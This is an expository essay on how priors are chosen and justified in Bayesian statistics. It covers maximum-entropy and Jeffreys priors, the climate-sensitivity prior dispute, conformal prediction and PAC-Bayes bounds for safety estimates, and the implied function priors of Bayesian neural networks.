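With no constraint, the maximum-entropy method gives each face of a die a probability of 1/6. If the only constraint is that the average throw is 4.5 instead of 3.5, the probabilities rise from 0.05 for a one to 0.35 for a six. Entropy stays the same when the cases are renumbered, but splitting one case into two changes the result. For a continuous unknown, the corresponding integral depends on the scale, so without constraints an analyst gets the uniform prior by working with p and the logarithmic prior by working with log p. Jaynes corrected this by measuring entropy relative to a background distribution that represents ignorance. Without constraints, however, the maximum-entropy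 prior is that background distribution, so the analyst must already have a neutral prior to use the method.

Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017) argue in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood* that the justifications for reference and maximum-entropy priors rely at least partly on large-sample approximations, which require a strong signal about the unknowns of interest. These priors are therefore least reliable where the data are weak, and weak data are the usual reason for wanting a neutral prior.

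### What a prior is supposed to be

Subjective Bayesians think the search for a neutral prior is a mistake. Bruno de Finetti opened his textbook by stating that probability does not exist, by which he meant that it exists only as someone's degree of belief. Subjective Bayesians hold that a person's probabilities should be coherent, so that no set of bets at those odds guarantees a loss, but two coherent people may disagree. Leonard Savage derived such probabilities in 1954 from axioms about rational choice between actions. Michael Goldstein argued in 2006 that the subjective approach is the only feasible one for many important practical problems. A uniform prior for p between 0 and 1 implies that p is 90% likely to exceed 0.1. On the subjective view, an assessor who uses this prior without believing that gets a posterior that doesn't represent anyone's belief.

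Objective Bayesians want the answer to depend on the evidence and the model, not on the analyst. Jeffreys looked for rules that would give scientists a shared starting point when they had no relevant knowledge. Jaynes held that two people with the same information should assign the same probabilities. But objective rules give different priors for a simple failure probability. Laplace's prior is Beta(1, 1) and Jeffreys' is Beta(0.5, 0.5). Jaynes argued that someone who does not even know whether both outcomes are possible should use a density proportional to 1/(p(1−p)), the limit of Beta(a, b) as both parameters go to zero. After a test without failures, that prior gives no usable posterior.

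James Berger defended the objective approach in 2006 on more modest grounds. He recommended formally derived priors partly because they have a good record of producing intervals with the right long-run coverage, and he warned against casual substitutes such as flat priors with arbitrary limits.

Many priors fit neither description. *Bayesian Inference* (2010) observes that analysts often choose priors for practical or computational reasons, without strong beliefs or much prior information.

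Gelman and colleagues doubt that the distinction between subjective and objective priors is relevant. They prefer to ask what information a prior contains and how it affects the result when combined with a particular likelihood. They note that 75 successes in 75 trials call for far more care over the prior than 40 in 75. The test record without failures calls for similar care.

Gelman and colleagues' main example is a published claim that attractive parents have more daughters. In a survey of about 3,000 people, the share of girls was 8 percentage points higher among the children of the most attractive parents, with a standard error of 3.3 points. A uniform prior on the true difference gives a 99.2% probability that attractive parents are more likely to have girls. But the share of girls at birth is very stable, at about 48.5%, and known differences between groups are around half a point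 or less. Gelman and colleagues therefore try a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. With this prior, the estimated difference falls to 0.2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the probability that the difference is positive falls to about 64%.

They call the second prior weakly informative, meaning that it excludes absurdly large effects without using everything known about the subject. They acknowledge that it dominates the result because the survey is so weak. But they argue that the uniform prior was no less influential, since it amounted to a strong claim that the difference could be large. The same uniform prior and sample size would have worked well if the true difference had been 5 points or more.

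They recommend simulating data from the prior and asking, "Could this prior generate the type of data we expect to see?" For the protection system, a uniform prior on p makes every number of failures from 0 to 1,000 equally likely. It therefore gives a 90% probability of more than 100 failures, which no engineer would expect from an emergency shutdown system. The logarithmic prior gives a 64% probability of no failures. This check shows that the uniform prior is unreasonable, but it cannot show that the logarithmic prior is right about failure rates below one in a million, because all such rates lead to nearly the same simulated data.

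### The dispute over climate sensitivity

Climate scientists have argued about neutral priors for two decades, with large consequences for a published risk estimate. Equilibrium climate sensitivity, S, is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. It is inversely related to the climate feedback λ, the extra heat that the planet radiates to space for each degree of warming:

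S = F/λ

F is the heating from doubled carbon dioxide, about 3.7 watts per square metre. The upper tail of S matters most for estimates of economic damage, and observations constrain it least.

*Constraining climate forecasts* (Frame, Booth and colleagues, 2005) examined how prior assumptions affect estimates of climate sensitivity (S). Lewis (2014), in *Paper justifying AR4’s use of a uniform prior for estimating climate sensitivity*, recounts that Frame and colleagues recommended a prior uniform in whichever quantity the user wants to know. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) followed this advice in its 2007 report, using priors uniform in S. Lewis, an independent researcher who has argued for lower estimates of S, is a party to the dispute, but critics with other views of the climate also rejected the recommendation. James Annan, in the blog post *comment on frame et al*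 (2006), credited the 2005 paper with a nice demonstration that equally natural descriptions of ignorance can give markedly different results.

In *Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models*, Annan and Hargreaves (2020) later measured the effect by applying three priors to the same observations. The first is uniform in S and the second is uniform in λ, both with S limited to 0.37–10 °C. The third is half of a Cauchy distribution, with a long tail and a median of 5 °C. The table gives the 5–95% ranges for S in degrees Celsius.

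| Evidence | Uniform in S | Uniform in λ | Half-Cauchy in S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming since the 19th century | 1.2–6.3 | 1.0–3.1 | 1.1–5.0 |
| Cooling in the last ice age | 1.0–4.2 | 0.5–3.0 | 1.0–3.8 |
| Year-to-year changes in heat balance | 1.2–6.9 | 1.1–3.2 | 1.2–5.2 |

For historical warming, the choice of prior hardly affects the lower end of the range but changes the upper end by a factor of two. Much of that difference is already present in the priors. The prior uniform in S assigns a 52% probability to values above 5 °C, compared with 4% for the prior uniform in λ.

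The year-to-year evidence shows why the data do not correct this. It gives an estimate for λ of 2.3 with a standard error of 0.7. An infinite sensitivity corresponds to λ = 0, which is only 3.3 standard errors away, so as S increases the likelihood levels off at about 0.5% of its peak. Under a prior uniform in S, each degree added to the permitted range therefore adds a little more probability to the tail. Raising the prior's upper limit from 10 to 20 °C moves the 95% bound from 6.9 to about 12 °C. The study behind these figures originally used a prior nearly uniform in λ. According to Lewis, the IPCC's 2007 report restated its results under a prior uniform in S, which raised the 95% bound from about 3.5 to 14.2 °C.

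Annan and Hargreaves argued in 2011 that the uniform prior on S could not produce meaningful results, and that reasonable assumptions put the 95% limit close to 4 °C. They did not offer another neutral prior. In *uniform prior dead at last* (2009), a blog post about that work, Annan wrote that there is no simple way to choose a prior and called their own Cauchy prior "fairly pathological". Its tail is so heavy that the expected loss is infinite, almost regardless of the observations, if damage rises steeply enough with temperature.

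Lewis used Jeffreys' rule to choose the prior. He first found that Frame and colleagues had mistakenly used posterior distributions where their method called for likelihoods, so their results did not correspond to the priors they stated. They published a correction, which a reader of Lewis's post quotes as raising the upper end of their 5–95% range under a uniform prior from 11.6 to 14.5 °C. Lewis then reanalysed their data with the Jeffreys prior and got a median of 2.4 °C. A method based on the likelihood alone, without any prior, gave very similar results. Using a uniform prior instead raised the median by almost half and nearly tripled the 95% bound.

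Lewis's Jeffreys prior looks far from neutral, because by S = 5 °C, for typical values of the model's other unknown, its density is less than a hundredth of its peak. Lewis expects most climate scientists to call it ridiculous for that reason, but he argues that the shape of a noninformative prior reflects how much the data can reveal about different values of S, not how plausible those values are. Annan and Hargreaves reject this approach as "see no evil". A prior that gives almost no weight to values about which the observations are uninformative treats the limits of the instruments as evidence against those values.

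The two sides are partly answering different questions. Lewis wants intervals that would contain the true value at the stated rate over many repeated studies, and their agreement with the results of a method that uses no prior is good evidence that his come close. Lewis and Grünwald (2017) found the same agreement using a larger body of evidence in *Objectively combining AR5 instrumental period and paleoclimate climate sensitivity evidence*, where a Jeffreys-type analysis and a non-Bayesian one both gave a 5–95% range of 1.1–4.05 °C. But someone deciding how much to spend against extreme warming needs the probability that S is high for the one Earth we have, given everything known, and good coverage over hypothetical repeated studies does not provide that probability.

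In *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity*, Curry (2011) thought that scientists knew too little to justify any single distribution, and she preferred methods that can represent ignorance as a range of probabilities. She thought the 4.5 °C limit that Annan and Hargreaves proposed for the IPCC might be a "false comfort".

Later work reduced the prior's influence mainly by combining more evidence. In *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (2020), Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, including Annan and Hargreaves, combined evidence on individual feedbacks with the historical and ancient climate records. Their main calculation, with a uniform prior on each feedback, gave a 5–95% range of 2.3–4.7 °C. The range stayed within 2.0–5.7 °C in all their robustness tests, which included a uniform prior on climate sensitivity (S). The upper end therefore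 rose by at most 1 °C, whereas with historical warming as the only evidence, the upper ends under the two uniform priors differed by more than 3 °C.

The choice of evidence was also subjective. Marvel and Webb (2024), in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth’s climate sensitivity*, kept a uniform prior on λ and compared two published estimates of ice-age conditions. One gave a 5–95% range of 1.17–3.69 °C for climate sensitivity and the other 2.61–4.72 °C. Marvel and Webb recommend that future assessments ask experts to state their priors openly, weight the experts equally at first, and then reweight them by the probability each prior assigned to the evidence. In their example, an expert with an extreme and very narrow prior loses almost all influence.

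The same rule would work less well for the protection system. After 1,000 demands without a failure, almost all the weight would move from the uniform prior, which gave that result a probability of 0.1%, to the logarithmic prior, which gave it 64%. But an expert who was certain that the system could never fail would have given it 100%, and would end up with more weight than the other two together.

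## Whether dependence on a prior disqualifies a safety estimate

Since no rule produces a prior that everyone has to accept, critics argue that estimates which depend on a prior are unfit for safety decisions. Their argument has four premises:

1. Safety decisions turn on rare or novel cases.
2. In those cases the posterior is largely the prior.
3. The evidence does not single out one prior.
4. An estimate that varies with an unforced choice should not carry a safety decision.

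The argument's conclusion is that safety decisions should not rest on Bayesian estimates. A choice is unforced if neither logic nor evidence requires it, so another competent analyst could have chosen differently. The first three premises are roughly right, with exceptions. Most of the disagreement is about the fourth, which would rule out much more than Bayesian estimates.

### The first three premises

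Engineers often need forecasts for conditions outside their records. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, give the examples of a power plant planning for a heatwave hotter than any day on record and an engine developing a fault absent from the model's data. Rare failures are similarly hard to forecast from records. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its most demanding safety level, although another part of the standard states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. But some safety decisions concern events common enough to measure, such as minor collisions, or reliability targets low enough to check by testing.

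The second premise is a matter of degree. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the uniform and Jeffreys priors gave 95% upper bounds of 0.003 and 0.0019 on the protection system's failure probability. Both bounds had been above 0.9 before the test, so their low values afterward came mostly from the data. The premise is stronger for novel inputs. For example, a Gaussian process is a Bayesian model with a prior over functions, in which a formula called the kernel sets how closely the function's values at different inputs are related. With the usual kernels, its forecast far from the data returns to the prior's mean and variance.

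Lawal and colleagues' results also support the third premise. They tried several kernels on each of seven engineering datasets and kept whichever did best on held-out data from the training conditions. On a ship turbine dataset, this selection replaced the default kernel and reduced the share of true values inside the 95% intervals from 100% to 80% at speeds above the training range. On a building heating dataset, it raised that share from 8% to 48% for a building design outside the training range. Data from the training conditions could not show which kernel would work outside them.

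Evidence from other sources can still exclude some priors, as birth records did in the study of attractive parents. The third premise is therefore easier to defend if it claims only that the evidence usually leaves several priors plausible. This weaker premise still supports the critics' argument if those priors lead to different decisions.

### Choices that every method makes

The fourth premise is too strong, because the operator who needed a 95% chance that the system would survive ten more demands could approve it under all three priors. A critic should object only when the variation between priors could change the decision, as it did when the requirement was a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 demands.

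Defenders of Bayesian methods mostly reply that every method involves choices the analyst could have made differently. Gelman and Hennig (2015), in *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, think subjectivity enters through more than the prior, since analysts also choose the method, the assumptions and the data to include. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) goes further and calls the distinction between choosing a likelihood and choosing a prior artificial, because both are assumptions about how the data arise.

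The building dataset shows how much such choices can matter in methods without an explicit prior. Lawal and colleagues trained models on buildings with glazing of up to 25% and used them to predict the heating load at 40%. The observed average was 25.4 kWh per square metre. Methods that use decision trees forecast 22.8, the same value as at 25% glazing, because a tree's prediction is constant beyond its last split. An ensemble of neural networks continued the trend and forecast 24.5. The Gaussian process moved back towards its prior mean and forecast 21.9. This Bayesian forecast was the least accurate of the three, though its interval widened. Each forecast depended on the method's assumption about designs outside the training data.

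The choice of calibration data can matter as much. In a dataset of jet engines, each engine contributes many rows of measurements. Lawal and colleagues calibrated four methods first on whole engines kept out of training, then on random rows, many from engines the model had already seen. Calibrating on rows made the intervals for remaining life 10–30% narrower, but they contained the true value for new engines 2 to 6 percentage points less often, and up to 12 points less often in the worst-affected group.

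A regulator who refuses to use any estimate still faces these choices, because the existing system then stays in service. If that system also injures people, keeping it amounts to judging that the new one is no better. Refusal is easier to defend when people lose little by going without the new system.

Defenders add that using a prior at least makes the assumptions explicit. An assessor who uses Beta(1, 9999) is claiming evidence equivalent to about 10,000 demands, nearly all successful, and a reviewer can ask to see it. A reviewer would find it harder to ask for the evidence behind a decision tree's constant forecast, because nobody chose that forecast as a belief about buildings. *Some discussions on the Read Paper "Beyond subjective and objective in statistics"* (2017) describes the subjective choices in statistical procedures as "either plainly acknowledged or hidden under the carpet".

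But choosing a prior openly doesn't make it correct. If the assessor has no records to support the 10,000 demands, the estimate is as unfounded as one with a hidden assumption. Gelman and Hennig themselves note that subjective priors are often overconfident. *Holes in Bayesian Statistics* (2020) responds to the charge of subjectivity by calling first for priors based on earlier data, and then for analysts to choose them transparently.

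Openness also helps less when few people can interpret the prior. Anyone can read that each weight in a network has a normal prior with standard deviation 0.1, but hardly anyone can tell what this implies about the network's behaviour on an unfamiliar road. Carles Gelada and Jacob Buckman argued with Andrew Gordon Wilson over this problem. *Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism in the Age of Modern AI*, by Fortuin, Khan and colleagues, describes a 2024 seminar where Bayesian researchers also discussed it, debating whether people can build priors for neural networks "that we actually believe in". Some participants thought that priors over functions, informed by experts, would be easier to specify. Others doubted that the weights mean anything a person could have beliefs about.

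Critics can accept this reply and conclude that, if every method involves choices that could have been made differently, the decision should not rest on any of them. Their case against priors in particular would be stronger if other methods could make a wrong choice harmless, or at least less harmful. Confidence bounds, conformal prediction and PAC-Bayes bounds all offer some protection of this kind.

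### What a 95% confidence bound promises

A confidence bound needs no prior. For each possible failure probability p, the analyst calculates how likely the test was to go at least as well as it did, and keeps the values of p for which this probability is 5% or more. With no failures in 1,000 demands, the condition is

(1 − p)^1000 ≥ 0.05

which gives p ≤ 0.003. The promise that at most 5% of tests give a bound below the true p holds even if p has a value that a Bayesian assessor would have thought absurd.

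The 95% describes how often the procedure gives a correct bound across all tests, not the probability that p is below 0.003 for the system at hand. Suppose developers submit 1,000 systems, of which 990 have p = 0.005 and ten have p = 0.0001. On average, about 6.6 of the 990 and 9.0 of the ten will complete 1,000 demands without a failure. The bound of 0.003 is then wrong for 42% of the systems that pass. The procedure still meets its 95% guarantee, because only about 4% of the bounds are too low over all 1,000 tests, including those with failures.

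A regulator who certifies only systems that pass would want to know the 42% figure. Calculating it requires knowing or assuming the proportion of bad systems among those submitted, which is a prior. The confidence bound needs no prior because it measures a different quantity.

Like the Jeffreys prior, the bound also depends on the engineers' choice of test plan. For the system that failed once, on the 1,000th demand, the 95% bound is 0.0047 if the engineers had planned exactly 1,000 demands and 0.0030 if they had planned to stop at the first failure. In both cases the guarantee assumes that the demands are independent and resemble those in service.

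### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a range for each forecast and guarantees how often such ranges contain the true value, a proportion known as coverage. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe the common split version. For 95% coverage the steps are:

1. Divide the labelled cases into two parts and train any model on the first.
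2. Use the model to forecast each of the m cases in the second part, the calibration set, and record the absolute errors.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the k-th, where k is 0.95 × (m + 1) rounded up. Call this error q.
4. For a new input, report the range from the model's forecast minus q to the forecast plus q.

With 999 calibration cases, q is the 950th smallest error. With fewer than 19, k is larger than m and the method has to return an infinite range. The guarantee for a new case with input X and outcome Y is

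P(Y lies in the range reported for X) ≥ 0.95

The proof assumes only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The new error is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000 errors, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the smallest 950. Cases drawn independently from one distribution are exchangeable.

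The ranges contain the true value at least 95% of the time even if the model is wrong. A model that returned random numbers would have large calibration errors, so its ranges would be wide enough to maintain that coverage. A Bayesian model can be used in the same way. *Conformal Bayes under Label Shift* (2026) describes a method that scores each possible outcome by how improbable it is under the Bayesian forecast, then calibrates the scores. The prior affects the size of the resulting sets, which grow for inputs far from the training data, but calibration preserves their coverage. *Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction* (2026) presents scores that make the sets more precise when prior information is accurate and limit the loss of precision when it conflicts with the data.

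This answers part of the fourth premise. If the cases are exchangeable, a bad prior makes the ranges less useful, but the guarantee still holds. Ordinary Bayesian intervals have no such protection against a prior that rules out the truth.

### Average coverage and particular cases

The guarantee is an average over all the cases that might arrive. Suppose the ranges contain the true value for 96% of common cases but for none of a subgroup that makes up 1% of the total. The average coverage is

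0.99 × 0.96 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.9504

so the method meets its 95% guarantee while failing every time in the subgroup. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose predictions are 95% accurate over all patients but always wrong for those under 25. For a vehicle, the subgroup might be pedestrians at night. The first premise of the critics' argument says that such cases are the ones that matter.

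A stronger guarantee would require 95% coverage at every input. Barber and colleagues restate a result by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman showing that no useful method can provide this without further assumptions. If inputs vary continuously, a method that guaranteed it for every distribution would have to give ranges of infinite average length at almost every input. This is because a finite dataset will almost never contain two cases with exactly the same input, so past cases can't limit what might happen at a new input unless one assumes that outcomes change smoothly.

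Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a fraction δ of all cases. A crude method achieves this by making the ranges wide enough to miss at most 0.05 × δ of all cases. Even if all the misses fall in one such subgroup, they are at most 5% of it. For subgroups of 1%, the overall coverage must be 99.95%. A finite range then requires at least 1,999 calibration cases, and if the errors follow a bell curve, the ranges are nearly 80% wider than for 95% coverage. Barber and colleagues prove that no method with this guarantee can do essentially better than such crude constructions.

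The problem becomes manageable if the analyst names the subgroups in advance and calibrates each one separately. Each subgroup then needs at least 19 calibration cases, so a subgroup that makes up 1% of cases needs a random calibration set of about 1,900. But this protects only the subgroups that the analyst has named and collected data for. The choice of subgroups is also discretionary, and a vehicle's developers may overlook the one that turns out to be dangerous.

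### Coverage when conditions change

Exchangeability fails if conditions in service differ from those in calibration. Suppose the subgroup with no coverage grows from 1% to 20% of cases. Average coverage falls to 0.8 × 0.96, or about 77%. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that if no event's probability changes by more than ρ, the guaranteed coverage falls by at most ρ. Here ρ is 0.19, so the guaranteed coverage is 76%, close to the 77% in this example. But an analyst who doesn't know how conditions will change has to assume a value for ρ.

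Lawal and colleagues measured the losses for 12 methods on their seven datasets. In their mild shift, the new cases mostly overlapped with the training data but came in a different mix. In their severe shift, the new cases came from outside the training range or from a changed regime, such as a new engine fault. The table gives the average coverage of 95% intervals for six of the methods.

| Method | Same conditions | Mild shift | Worst subgroup, mild shift | Severe shift |
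|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Ensemble of networks | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Split conformal | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Weighted conformal | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88, where it answers |

Under severe shift, coverage was between 0.40 and 0.75 for the 11 methods that always produce an output. Split conformal prediction did worse than the Bayesian neural network, even though only the conformal method has a guarantee when conditions don't change. The two Gaussian process methods had the highest coverage, partly because they had the widest intervals. A test that accounted for both interval width and misses found no consistent ranking of the methods, though with seven datasets it could have missed a real difference.

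The weighted method gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new one, and gives no estimate if too few do. Under severe shift, it gave no estimate for 85% of cases on average. On a concrete-strength dataset, it gave estimates for only 3% of cases and covered 67% of those. Giving no estimate is still sensible for most inputs outside the training range, where calibration errors carry no information about future errors. Applied consistently, the fourth premise would rule out estimates for those inputs from any method, with or without a prior.

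The weights are exactly right only if the analyst knows how much more common each kind of input has become and if outcomes still depend on inputs as before. Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, deal with the more realistic case of estimated weights. They prove limits on the failure rate that depend on the error in the weights and on how far the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. *Conformal Bayes under Continuous Label Shift* (2026) uses a set of candidate shifts instead of relying on one estimate. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, observe that most remedies require prior information about the type of shift to expect, and instead estimate the loss of coverage from unlabelled data. But unlabelled data can't reveal a change in how outcomes depend on inputs, so the analyst still has to make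 some assumption about that.

Bayesian deep learning doesn't require exchangeability, since a Bayesian model can describe how cases depend on one another in time and space. Papamarkou and colleagues count this as an advantage, and it is one when the analyst knows the form of the dependence. Otherwise the analyst has replaced one assumption that may be false with another. The low coverage of the Bayesian neural network under severe shift shows that a Bayesian model's assumptions can fail too.

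### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds use a prior but don't require it to be right. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, starts with a bound due to Olivier Catoni. Let π be a prior over predictors, fixed before the data are seen, and let ρ be any other distribution over them, including one chosen after looking at the data. Write r for a predictor's error rate on n training cases and R for its true error rate. For any ε between 0 and 1 and any positive number λ fixed in advance, the following holds for every ρ at once, with probability at least 1 − ε over the draw of the training data:

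average of R under ρ ≤ average of r under ρ + λ/(8n) + (KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/ε))/λ

KL(ρ‖π) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far ρ is from the prior π. If ρ puts all its weight on one predictor θ with prior probability π(θ), the divergence is log(1/π(θ)).

The proof shows why the bound holds even if the prior is wrong. For any single predictor chosen in advance, a standard inequality limits how far its training error is likely to fall below its true error. The inequality still holds when averaged over the prior, because the prior does not depend on the data. The last step replaces the prior with ρ in that average and adds a term for the divergence between them. The proof does not assume that the prior gives more weight to good predictors, but it does assume that the training cases are independent draws from the distribution the predictor will face in use.

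Suppose a developer picks one network from a long list fixed in advance, and the network makes errors on 2% of 10,000 training cases. With ε = 0.05 and λ = 1,000, the bound on its true error rate depends on the prior as follows.

| Prior probability of the chosen network | Bound on its true error rate |
|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 4.0% |
| 10⁻¹² | 6.3% |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 27% |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 234% |

The last bound is true but useless. A prior that excluded the chosen network would make the bound infinite, so a bad prior produces a certificate that is visibly useless. Under Bayes' rule, a prior that excludes the truth can instead produce a narrow posterior around the wrong value.

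The prior still has to be good for the bound to be useful. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) calls the PAC-Bayes prior an analytical device, which the learning algorithm may not use. Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, think this understates what the prior has to do. They calculate that Catoni's bound can certify an error rate of 1.5% from 60,000 training cases, with 96.5% confidence, only if the prior gives a total probability of at least 5.3 × 10⁻¹² to predictors with less than 1.65% training error. On a standard set of handwritten digits, random guessing would achieve that training error with a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰. Even a prior that sorted the digits perfectly into 20 clusters and only guessed their labels would give such predictors a probability of just 1.9 × 10⁻²⁰.

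Researchers often use part of the data to build the prior and the rest to calculate the bound. Picard-Weibel and colleagues compared 14 published bounds of this kind with a simpler procedure that uses the second part only as a test set. The simpler procedure gave a better bound in 13 cases. For the network in the table, 2% errors on 10,000 separate test cases would give a 95% bound of about 3.2% from the same standard inequality, without a prior. PAC-Bayes bounds are therefore more useful when there are too few cases to set some aside, which is also when a good prior is hardest to justify.

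Both kinds of bound limit average error, provided conditions don't change. Even if a certificate correctly bounds the error at 4%, the network could get every case wrong in a subgroup that makes up 1% of all cases.

Another guarantee holds even if conditions change. Fortuin and colleagues report that Daniel Roy, at the 2024 seminar, described an algorithm that spreads weight over a set of policies and shifts it towards those that have done well, much as Bayes' rule would. Whatever the data, the amount by which its total loss exceeds that of the best policy in the set is bounded, and the bound is larger if that policy started with a small weight. With ten policies, equal starting weights and 10,000 decisions, the standard bound allows about 107 more failures on average than the best policy would have had. That may be acceptable for a system that recommends films, but not for one where a single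 failure can kill. The best of the ten policies may also be unsafe itself.

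## What a prior over network weights says about functions

A prior over a neural network's weights is hard to interpret because analysts' knowledge of a problem is about the outputs. But every prior over weights implies a prior over functions from inputs to outputs, and analysts can calculate that function prior exactly for very wide networks.

### From random weights to random functions

Take a network with one input x, one output and H hidden units:

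f(x) = v₁ h(u₁x + a₁) + … + v_H h(u_H x + a_H)

The activation h is a fixed nonlinear function, commonly the ReLU, which returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose each u and each a has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and each v has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 2/H. Drawing a value for every weight determines f(x) for all x, so each draw gives a complete function. Many draws show what a typical function looks like under the prior.

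The spread of these functions at a given x comes from adding up the hidden units. The input to each unit, ux + a, has variance x² + 1. The ReLU sets it to zero half the time, so the average of h² is (x² + 1)/2. The variance of the output is therefore

H × (2/H) × (x² + 1)/2 = x² + 1

Before training, the output has a standard deviation of 1 at x = 0 and about 10 at x = 10. An analyst who chose a variance of 1 for the input weights may not have intended this increase. If each v had variance 2 instead of 2/H, a network with 1,000 hidden units would give outputs about 32 times as large.

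Radford Neal showed in the 1990s what happens as H grows. The output is a sum of many small independent contributions, so by the central limit theorem it approaches a normal distribution. The outputs at any finite set of inputs also become jointly normal, which makes the function prior a Gaussian process. Its kernel is

k(x, x′) = 2 × average of h(ux + a) h(ux′ + a)

where the average is over the prior for u and a. *Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) gives the conditions for Neal's result as a bounded activation and independent output weights whose variance shrinks in proportion to 1/H. According to *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021), later work extended the result to ReLU networks and to networks with many layers, and showed that under mild conditions the posterior converges as well. If the output weights have infinite variance, the limit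 is not a Gaussian process.

Neal proved that the limit exists but did not give formulas for the kernel. Williams, in *Computing with Infinite Networks*, derived them for some activations, so predictions for an infinitely wide network could be calculated in time proportional to n³ for n training cases. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) used the same approach for exact Bayesian regression with deep networks. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports that finite networks used in the literature may be very close to the limit. However, the weight prior and the architecture fix the kernel before training, so the infinitely wide network cannot learn features from the data.

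### How variance, activation and depth change the functions

The activation determines how functions behave at inputs far from zero. A ReLU network becomes a straight line beyond its last bend, so the prior's spread keeps growing with distance. With a bounded activation such as tanh, the spread levels off. With a cosine activation, functions keep oscillating and their spread stays about the same everywhere.

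The effect of weight variance depends on the activation function. For an infinitely wide cosine network with one input, the correlation between the outputs at two points a distance r apart is roughly exp(−s²r²/2), where s is the prior standard deviation of the input weights. If s = 1, outputs one unit apart have a correlation of 0.61. If s = 3, the correlation is 0.01, so knowing one output barely helps predict the other. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every weight multiplies the output by 2 for each layer of weights, or by 1,024 for ten layers, without changing the function's shape.

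Depth also makes outputs at different inputs more alike. For example, suppose two equally bright images have no lit pixels in common. In a wide ReLU network without biases, whose weight variances keep the size of the output steady from layer to layer, the prior correlation between the outputs for these images is 0.32 with one hidden layer, 0.60 with three and 0.87 with ten. The analyst would have specified the same kind of normal prior on the weights in each case.

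In classification, the weight prior can favour some classes even if nobody intended it to. Silvestro and Andermann (2020), in *Prior choice affects ability of Bayesian neural networks to identify unknowns*, drew weights from four different priors and ran virus data through the untrained networks. The five classes had unequal probabilities under every prior. The same posterior probability can therefore reflect different amounts of evidence. For a class to reach 93%, the data must multiply its odds by 53 if its prior probability was 20%, but by 252 if it was 5%.

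### The exchange between Gelada, Buckman and Wilson

Around the end of 2019, the machine-learning researcher Carles Gelada claimed on Twitter that Bayesian neural networks make no sense. Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University wrote a defence of them. Gelada and Buckman then explained the objection in a long blog post, because they thought most replies had missed it.

Their argument starts from the flexibility of neural networks, which can fit a training set perfectly even if some of its labels are wrong. Take correctly labelled training data D and add a few new inputs with wrong labels. Some setting of the weights fits the whole collection. Call the resulting function g, and call the true function f. Both fit D perfectly, so the likelihood is 1 for each, and Bayes' rule leaves their relative probability where it was:

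p(f | D) / p(g | D) = p(f) / p(g)

If the prior gives f and g equal probability, the posterior does too, and their predictions on the new inputs get equal weight. If the prior favours f by 1,000 to 1, so does the posterior. More data would rule out g, but a flexible network can always represent another function that fits the larger dataset and fails on other inputs. Gelada and Buckman conclude that a Bayesian neural network gives useful uncertainty estimates only if its prior favours functions that generalise, and that Bayesians should provide evidence that their priors do.

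In *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, Wilson (2020) agrees that the prior over functions is what matters, and that a vague prior placed directly on functions would be disastrous. But the architecture already structures the functions. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same small filters to every part of an image, so even a vague prior on its weights favours functions that recognise a pattern wherever it appears. Wilson adds that this structure is also why ordinary training works.

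Wilson argues that the main benefit of the Bayesian approach is averaging over the many weight settings that fit the training data well but disagree on new cases. A deep ensemble trains the same network several times from different random starting points and averages the results, which in his view approximates Bayesian averaging. Gelada and Buckman had treated the success of ensembles as evidence against Bayesian neural networks. Wilson accepts that any prior will be imperfect and asks critics what they would use instead.

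Both sides therefore accept that a prior that gives f and g the same probability would be useless. They disagree about whether normal priors on weights do this. Gelada and Buckman suspect that they do, because these priors give similar density to nearby weight settings, and training usually moves the weights very little. They label this part speculation, and the argument is incomplete because the prior probability of a function is the total over all the weight settings that produce it. Even at equal density, functions that generalise could have far more probability if far more weight settings produce them.

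Gelada and Buckman accept that Bayesian neural networks generalise in practice, but suggest this may be because the usual approximations stay far from the true posterior. Approximation can distort the result. One popular method fits a separate normal distribution to each weight, and with activations such as tanh, its forecast moves back towards the prior forecast as the network gets wider, even on the same data. But Silvestro and Andermann used long sampling runs designed to converge on the true posterior. They trained their networks on 500 handwritten digits from five classes, and the networks correctly identified 91–93% of new digits from those classes. This is evidence that ordinary weight priors favour functions that generalise to inputs like the training data, at least in small networks.

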